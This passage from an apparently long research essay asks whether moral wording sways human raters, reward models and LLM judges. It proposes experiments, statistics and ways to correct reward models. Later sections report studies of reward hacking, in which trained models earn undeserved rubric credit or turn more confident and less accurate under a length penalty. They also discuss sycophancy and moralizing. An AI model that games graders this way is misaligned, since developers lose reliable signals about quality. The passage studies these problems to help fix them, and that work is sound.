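Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score without interacting with the feature under test. The first assumption is doubtful for moral wording. A model that moralizes a text may also make it longer and more confident, and a model that removes moral words may delete "dishonest" along with the reason it expresses. Rewriting twice doesn't cancel changes like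 these, so people still have to read the pairs.

### Readers who check the pairs

One group of people should check the pairs and another should choose between them, and the researcher should set the rule for discarding pairs in advance. Liga and colleagues did this for their short phrases. They kept a pair only if at least four of the five annotators picked the intended version as better, at least four saw the intended kind of standard in it (moral or otherwise), and the median moral rating fell within set limits. Of 242 pairs, 227 passed, but 9 of the 89 moral pairs failed. Whole arguments offer more room for accidental changes, so a researcher should expect to lose a larger share.

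Researchers could accept a pair of matched rewrites only if at least four of five readers say that both versions give the same reasons and reach the same verdict. If one version contains an extra premise and each reader has a 60 percent chance of noticing it, the pair would pass about 9 percent of the time. With three readers and a simple majority, it would pass 35 percent of the time.

The readers should also say which version sounds more moralizing, because a word count can't establish that. The word list behind *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a collection of moralizing passages, includes words such as "guise" that are moralizing only in some contexts, so annotators decide whether a given use counts.

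### Confident wording and missed errors

It also helps to ask the readers which version sounds more confident, because "profoundly wrong" is more emphatic than "wrong" and confidence alone can affect how people judge a text. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models answer requests such as summarizing a news article or explaining how to do something, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of online raters scored the answers' overall quality, and a second looked for errors. A third group's ratings of assertiveness confirmed that the instructions had worked. The researchers then checked some of the answers for errors themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

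| Instruction | Raters reported a factual error | Researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most, even though raters were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers' figures are rough: they correspond to 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the true error rates could be equal. If so, raters should have reported errors about equally often in both, but they reported three times as many in the cautious answers.

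The models wrote new answers under each instruction, so this was not a matched-rewrite experiment. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. The result is still good evidence that tone can make human raters miss mistakes, and it suggests two additions to a test of moral wording.

One control is a third ending that is emphatic without being moralized, such as "So the answer is clear, completely clear: it would be wrong." It has the same number of words as the other endings but only one moral word. If raters like it as much as the moralized ending, they are responding to confidence.

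The other addition is a separate group of raters who look for the flaw in each argument. If 60 percent find it in the plain version and only 50 percent in the moralized one, moral words are making bad reasoning harder to notice. If both figures are 60 percent but raters in the main experiment still prefer the moralized version, the words probably make raters view the argument more favorably in some other way.

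### Collecting blind choices

Raters should not know who wrote the arguments or what the experiment is about. Its purpose is hard to hide when the two texts give the same reasons and differ only in how strongly they condemn the landlord. Including pairs with different reasons helps to disguise it, as do filler pairs that differ in something else, such as formality. The researcher should randomize which version appears first and show each rater only one pair per argument.

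Raters should be asked which argument is better reasoned, but that doesn't guarantee they will judge only the reasoning. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that models had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the accuracy of an answer's facts doesn't depend on the request. A bad overall impression had apparently affected how raters judged the facts. A good impression could similarly affect how they judge reasoning, so the experiment needs pairs of arguments that give identical reasons.

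Raters should also give their own verdict on each case, since people who disagree with a condemnation may dislike it more when it is stronger. It is better to ask for this verdict after they choose, because earlier questions can change later answers. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just checked for specific errors gave those errors more weight in their overall scores.

### How many choices, and how many arguments

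If the moralized version really wins 55 to 45, a researcher needs about 780 independent choices for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent level:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. The 0.05 is the distance from an even split. Smaller effects take far more data. Detecting a preference of 52.4 percent, which Juzek and Ward found for the words that Llama overuses, would take about 3,400 choices.

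These figures assume that every choice comes from a different rater and a different argument. In practice, many raters judge the same pair, and moral wording will suit some arguments better than others. Suppose the moralized version wins 55 percent of choices on average, but that share varies between arguments with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The table shows how many choices the experiment then needs if each rater makes only one.

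| Arguments | Choices per argument | Total choices |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 | 3,600 |
| 70 | 20 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 |

With 31 arguments or fewer, no number of raters is enough. Writing more arguments is therefore usually better than recruiting more raters.

Raters' tastes also differ. If each rater makes ten choices and their tastes vary as much as the arguments do, the variance of the estimate in the 70-argument design rises by about a fifth. There is evidence that tastes in style vary a lot. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that people in one large dataset strongly preferred lists to paragraphs on average, but estimated that 18 percent had the opposite preference.

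A mixed-effects model accounts for both kinds of variation. A simple version is

log-odds of choosing A over B = q × (difference in soundness) + (b + u + v) × (difference in moral wording)

Each difference is 1, 0 or −1, depending on which argument is sound and which is moralized. The weight q measures how much raters value soundness, and b measures how much moral wording sways them on average. The random effects u and v let that influence vary by rater and by argument, respectively. An estimate of b clearly above zero would support the claim for raters and arguments in general, not just those in the experiment.

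Testing whether moral wording helps flawed arguments more than sound ones requires another term in the statistical model and a larger sample. Distinguishing a 55 percent preference for moral wording among flawed pairs from an even split among sound pairs takes about 1,565 independent choices for each kind of pair. In total, that is four times as many choices as are needed to detect the 55 percent preference alone.

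### Running the same pairs through a model

Testing a reward model is easier because it gives the same text the same score every time. The researcher scores both versions of each pair and averages the differences. If the moralized versions score 0.24 higher on average and contain three more moral words per 100, the reward model gives each extra word per 100 a weight of w = 0.08. If the scores don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the researcher has to rescale them first. The sample size is the number of arguments. If the average difference is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1, the test needs about 200 pairs.

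A model judge should see each pair in both orders, in separate conversations, and answer the same question as the human raters. The researcher can also count how often either kind of model prefers a flawed moralized argument to a sound plain one, and compare that with how often it prefers the flawed argument when both are plain.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three model judges this way. For each feature, GPT-4o wrote answers to 100 questions, rewrote them to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote them again to reduce it, following the procedure of Reber and colleagues. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human choice.

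People chose the longer answer in 33.7 percent of pairs, and the reward models chose it in 60.1 percent. People chose the answer with more jargon in 20.9 percent of pairs, and the reward models chose it in 47.5 percent. Both usually preferred lists, at similar rates. The model judges chose the answer that agreed more with the user about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people were split about evenly. On average across the features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs.

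That last figure probably overstates the models' errors, because the people often disagreed with each other. The paper's agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people voting at random would score 75 percent if they never called a tie, and 71 percent if they called one a third of the time. The actual rate was 71.9 percent for length and 74.1 percent for agreement with the user. When agreement is this close to chance, a model can disagree with the majority often without having a strong bias. An experiment on moral wording should analyze the individual choices instead of treating the majority of three as the right answer.

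The test also needs a standard other than agreement with human preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues consider a model well calibrated when it matches those preferences, but here the preferences may themselves be biased. If people and a reward model both choose the moralized version 60 percent of the time, the model counts as well calibrated even though both favor an argument that is no better than the alternative.

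### Looking for moral words in existing preferences

It takes less work to label the preference pairs that developers already have and check which features predict the choices. Sharma and colleagues did this with 23 features. GPT-4 judged which answer in each pair was more truthful, more empathetic and so on, and the researchers coded each judgment as 1 or −1, or as 0 if there was no difference. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gave each feature a weight. It correctly predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices, nearly as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (about 72 percent).

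The features didn't include moral wording, but adding it would take only one more question per pair. Its weight would show whether answers with more moral language tend to win, after allowing for the other labeled features, but not whether the language is the reason. A rater may have preferred an answer for a reason no label records, such as its mention of a clause in the lease. Moral wording may also affect the other labels, by influencing which answer GPT-4 calls more "logically sound".

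Sharma and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the choice of features by leaving out one at a time. The weights changed somewhat, but the general pattern held. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on any single feature on the list, but it provides little evidence about features that were never on it.

The two methods can give very different results, as they do for jargon. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters preferred that answer 54.4 percent of the time. From a regression on such data, one could easily conclude that people like jargon. Yet when Bharadwaj and colleagues varied jargon separately, people chose the answer with more of it only 20.9 percent of the time. The raters and questions were different, and jargon may be more noticeable when little else differs. But the answers with jargon in the training data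 may also have been better in other ways.

Some newer methods find the features automatically. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports a feature that responds to ethical considerations, such as privacy, respect and responsible communication, and is more active in answers that people prefer. This feature concerns what an answer discusses, so the finding isn't evidence about moral wording.

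Movva and colleagues applied a similar technique to seven preference datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which summarizes the difference between two answers as a few features from a learned set, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length. The table includes several features that involve morality, and a positive number means the more moral or judgmental answer was more likely to win.

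| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Turns a practical question into an ethical, philosophical or systemic critique | −36 points |
| PRISM | Makes moral or political judgments, or raises controversial topics | −8 points |
| Arena | Gives detailed explanations and ethical reasoning instead of a minimal reply | −2 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses strongly evaluative, emotional language about the user's behavior | +2 points |
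| HH-RLHF | Expresses emotions or moral judgments | +5 points |

The smaller figures may be noise, but the first is one of the largest effects in its dataset. It counts against the idea that people reward moral language wherever it appears. This dislike also varied in strength with the raters' education, which is another reason to let the effect differ between raters.

However, those answers changed the subject as well as the wording. In the same dataset, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically center or left. Movva and colleagues concluded from examples that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. One user wanted ideas for a formal outfit and got advice about renting or thrift shopping. The raters may have disliked ethical critiques because they were irrelevant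 too. If so, they could still prefer moralized answers when the question is about right and wrong.

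## How to reduce the effect

Developers can try to reduce the effect when raters judge answers, when analysts turn the ratings into rankings, when a reward model is trained on the ratings, and in the written standards for the model's behavior. The measured results are for other features of wording, mostly length, so applying them to moral words is an inference.

### Asking raters narrower questions

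A single overall score lets raters reward anything they like about an answer, including its tone. Kilov and colleagues instead asked five questions about each pair of answers, one for each of their tasks, and the results differed by question. In their first experiment, GPT-4o's answers beat those of non-experts on four of the five. An overall score would have hidden the exception, which was combining reasons into a clear conclusion. Only Llama 3.3 beat the non-experts on that question.

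In the second experiment, which removed morally loaded words from the scenarios and added irrelevant details, three of the six models did worse than non-experts at identifying the morally relevant features. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an estimated chance of about 41 percent of beating a non-expert. No model differed reliably from people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions. Removing the loaded words may have made the features harder for models to spot, but the scenarios were also new and had more irrelevant details, and most of the raters were British instead of North American.

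Narrow questions leave less room for tone to affect ratings, but raters may still not judge each one separately. In the 2024 Moral Turing Test, people who favored a passage on one question tended to favor it on the others. Kilov and colleagues did not test for this pattern. They suggest matching the styles by having a language model rephrase the human answers, or having people rephrase the model's. This would reduce the effect of wording more than extra questions can, provided the rephrasing keeps the reasons intact.

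### Rubrics for particular dilemmas

Rubrics can go further by listing what a good answer to a particular question contains. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria per dilemma and gave each a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed each rubric. A model then judges whether an answer meets each criterion.

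A rubric for the tenant's question might give 3 points for noting that the lease allows deductions only for damage by the tenant, 2 for establishing who caused the damage, and none for using the words "cruel" and "heartless".

This kind of rubric seems to limit bias from agreement with the verdict well. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rubrics also show where reasoning is weak. The models tested in 2025 met 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 percent of those about weighing considerations against each other.

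Writing the criteria accounts for most of the cost. Grading is cheap, since an open-weight judge that cost $1.91 to run agreed with the experts almost as well as GPT-5, which cost $156. Longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion, so the benchmark also reports a score per 1,000 characters, based on average length. This correction is blunt because it halves the score of a model that writes twice as much, even if every sentence is useful.

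### Whether wording can sway a rubric grader

The evidence is mixed on whether telling graders to ignore style reduces the effect. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, gave two open models this instruction and had them grade student answers from 1 to 10. When the researchers rewrote essays in informal language, Llama 3.3 took off an average of 1.9 points and Qwen 2.5 took off 1.2. Mathematics and programming answers lost little or nothing. There were only 20 essays, and slang may have blurred some of their arguments, but the instruction didn't solve the problem.

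*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, reports that model judges grading exam answers showed no bias toward length. The difference is probably due to how specific the rubrics were. Jadhav and colleagues' rubric described levels of overall quality, such as "partially correct". The exam rubrics listed the points for each part and included an official answer, which accounted for nearly all of the rubrics' effect. Ethical questions rarely have an official answer, so a moral rubric probably protects against bias less than an exam rubric does, but more than a general scale.

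The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that judges' verdicts change when the same rubric criterion is worded differently. A criterion such as "recognizes the violation of the tenant's dignity" may lead the judge to look for those words.

Training a model against a rubric makes such weaknesses more serious, because the model can learn to exploit them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models check the grader's decisions. On the medical questions, the share of newly earned credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with a better one.

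Of the credits wrongly given across all the main runs, 21 percent went to answers that were on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. Another 17 percent went to answers that made the main claim without the required reason or qualification. Moral labels could earn undeserved points in both ways. For example, an answer that only mentions "the tenant's rights" might pass a criterion that requires an explanation of why the tenant has a right to the money.

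Accurate grading wasn't enough on its own. In the medical run with the better grader, the three strong judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were lopsided, since about 90 percent of their weight rewarded including something and only 9 percent concerned errors or unwanted content.

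*MoReBench* may have the same weakness. Its published percentages imply that criteria with positive weights also carry about 90 percent of the total weight. A model trained on such rubrics would score higher by mentioning every possible consideration, and would probably use more moral vocabulary as a result. Rubrics for training should therefore subtract points for condemnation that goes beyond the reasons given. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers an easier defense, which is to ignore a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step so that the model can't rely on any one of them. This makes existing criteria harder to exploit, but it doesn't add a penalty if the rubric lacks one.

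### Rewriting answers as premises and a conclusion

Raters could also judge each argument after someone has reduced it to its premises and conclusion. The second adviser's answer would become "The lease allows deductions only for damage by the tenant; the tenant did not cause this damage; so the landlord may not keep the deposit." The first adviser's answer would reduce to the same argument, so the two would get the same rating unless "cruel" counts as a separate premise.

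*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested a skill this would require. Models were given arguments from three *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles and had to recover the conclusion from the premises, or the premises from the conclusion. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses correct claims or adds wrong ones.

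Much of the shortfall came from the format of the answers. Models often listed several conclusions when the answer key had one. They also split a compound claim into two correct halves, and the judge could give no credit for either. When the researchers told models how many premises to supply, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on those questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.49 to 0.67. So even a test built around premises and conclusions can measure presentation. The judge also agreed only moderately with a human grader, and there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

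A more worrying result for grading by reconstruction is that removing the source passage barely hurt the models' ability to recover conclusions, and often helped. GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.54 to 0.68 in one condition. The models had apparently learned these standard arguments already. A model asked to reconstruct a student's muddled case against lying might therefore write the well-known argument the case resembles, and the student would get credit for reasoning that isn't there. People would have to compare each reconstruction with the original, which is slow, so the method is best suited to checking a sample of ratings.

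### Adjusting rankings for moral density

Websites that rank models by users' votes already adjust for some features of style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method used for Chatbot Arena, which adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds of A beating B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (difference in style)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, and γ is the weight that voters seem to give the feature. Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold text. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena later added emojis and emotional tone to the adjustment. The code released with LMArena's *Arena-Rank* accepts other features, so adding moral density would take little work.

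Suppose model A beats model B in 60 percent of votes on ethical questions. The odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the log-odds are 0.405. If A's answers have three more moral words per 100, and each of those words adds γ = 0.1 to the log-odds, moral density accounts for 0.3. Subtracting this leaves 0.105, or a win rate of about 53 percent.

Moral density needs a different scale from length. LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so that 20 extra tokens count for more when the answers are short. But many answers contain no moral words, and when one answer in a pair has none, this scale gives the maximum difference whether the other has one moral word or ten. Using the plain difference in density avoids this.

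A bigger problem is that γ is estimated from ordinary votes, so it can include credit for reasons that came with the moral words. Suppose matched rewrites show that each moral word adds only 0.04 by itself, and the other 0.06 comes from premises the words help to state, such as the tenant's right to the money. The adjustment should then remove 0.12, which leaves A at 57 percent. Removing 0.3 also takes away credit for A's better reasoning. If voters responded only to the premises, A should keep the full 60 percent.

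LMSYS likewise warns that its analysis of length is observational and that longer answers may also be better. For moral wording, the best remedy is to estimate γ from matched rewrites and then apply it to the votes. The estimate should use only ethical questions, because the effect of wording can depend on context. In Arena's data on tone, for example, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

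An adjusted ranking doesn't change what models write. A reward model trained on the same votes will still learn whatever preference they contain.

### Correcting the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected reward models by training them further on examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature was rejected. To make these examples, they took preference pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. They mixed these pairs with ordinary ones for the training. The table shows how often the reward models disagreed with the human majority before and after.

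| Feature | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | +4.7 points |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Two features got worse because the reward models had shown no excess preference for them, so the training overcorrected. A developer should therefore measure a reward model's preference for moral words before trying to remove it.

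For moral wording, always putting the feature in the losing answer seems a mistake, because it could teach the reward model to dislike moral words. Matched rewrites labeled as ties are a better fit. A tie says that each version should win half the time, so the training loss is

−½ log P(A beats B) − ½ log P(B beats A)

This is smallest when the two scores are equal, which neither rewards nor punishes the extra words.

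Ordinary preference pairs will still train the reward model to favor moralized vocabulary. In a simple model with N ordinary pairs that imply a weight w on moral density, and M ties with similar gaps in density, the fitted weight is roughly w × N / (N + M). With 1,000 ordinary ethical pairs and 3,000 ties, a weight of 0.08 would fall to 0.02. The rewrites need the same human checks as in an experiment, because the reward model would learn to ignore any reason that the rewriting removed.

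Another option is to give the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for style, and use only the quality score in RLHF. Researchers have tried this kind of separation for length. It works only to the extent that the model can distinguish quality from style. If careful arguments contain more moral words, some of the credit for careful reasoning may go to the style score and be left out of RLHF.

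A correction can also look better than it is. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) applied a published length correction to five reward models. Across all the answers in one test set, the average correlation between reward and length, ignoring sign, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter ones, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. RLHF depends on this comparison within each question, because it makes the higher-scoring answers to that question more likely.

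### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

Removing one bias can also strengthen another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. The table compares training with no penalty to training with the largest penalty.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
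| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and the length would have missed the problem. Confidence and accuracy didn't change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty was the cause. A plausible explanation is that a model that has to be brief drops hedges to save space, and reward models tend to give high scores to the confident answers that remain.

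The same thing could happen with moral words and, say, legal jargon. In the earlier bell-curve calculation, moral density rose by w × s² / t. With a second rewarded feature, the two rises are

moral density: (w₁s₁² + w₂c) / t

jargon: (w₂s₂² + w₁c) / t

where c is the covariance of the two features in the starting model's answers. Suppose both have a weight of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 2 words per 100, and t is 0.5. Suppose also that answers with more of one tend to have less of the other, with a correlation of −0.5, so c is −2. Both then rise by 0.32 words per 100. If the developer sets the weight on moral words to zero, moral density falls by 0.32, but the rise in jargon doubles to 0.64. The reward for moral words had been holding jargon back.

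If the two features usually occur together instead (c = 2), the correction reduces the rise in jargon from 0.96 to 0.64. Moral density still rises by 0.32, even though it isn't rewarded directly, because text with more jargon also tends to contain more moral words.

Tests on a fixed set of answers can't reliably show whether a correction has removed a bias or shifted it to another feature. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a real fix, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical results on such a set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome also depends on the language model being trained, which writes answers that aren't in the set. To tell the outcomes apart, a developer has to train a model with and without the correction, then compare the two versions' answers for quality and for surface features other than the one corrected.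 None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all of this evidence.

They recommend using at least two starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. When correcting for moral density, a developer should also track jargon and blind ratings of the reasoning, since ethics has no equivalent of a trivia score. Their training experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ in larger systems.

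Penalizing the density of moral words could make a model more sycophantic. When a user has treated someone badly, the penalty would push the model away from "that was unfair to your sister" and toward "I can see why you did that," which contains no moral words. In 14,375 replies to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault, Lamparth and colleagues found that the replies endorsing the user's behavior were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a penalty on length may favor them too.

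### What developers tell their models

Unlike a penalty on words, written standards can take context into account. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists lecturing or moralizing when no one asked among the failings of an overcautious model. In its 2022 training method, Anthropic had already told the model that chose between answers to avoid preachy ones. The first version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, said in 2024 that refusals should never be preachy.

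Such rules are about whether a moral comment is called for. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to draft a letter telling a tenant that he is keeping the deposit because of a burst pipe. Adding a paragraph about greed would be moralizing, but the chatbot could tell the landlord that the lease doesn't allow this deduction without moralizing, even though he didn't ask. That sentence contains no moral words, protects the tenant, and may save the landlord a lawsuit.

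A model that has learned only to avoid preaching might leave that sentence out. *MoReBench* gives examples of such omissions. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health support, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to consider the patients. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often offered a detached analysis and a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. The constitution also warns against deliberate vagueness, but a reward that only favored low moral density would not discourage it.

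Developers need to measure both how often a model adds unrequested moral comments to practical answers and how many of the relevant considerations it raises when a question is ethical. They can count the comments and use rubrics to check the considerations. A good correction would reduce the unrequested comments without making the model raise fewer relevant considerations.
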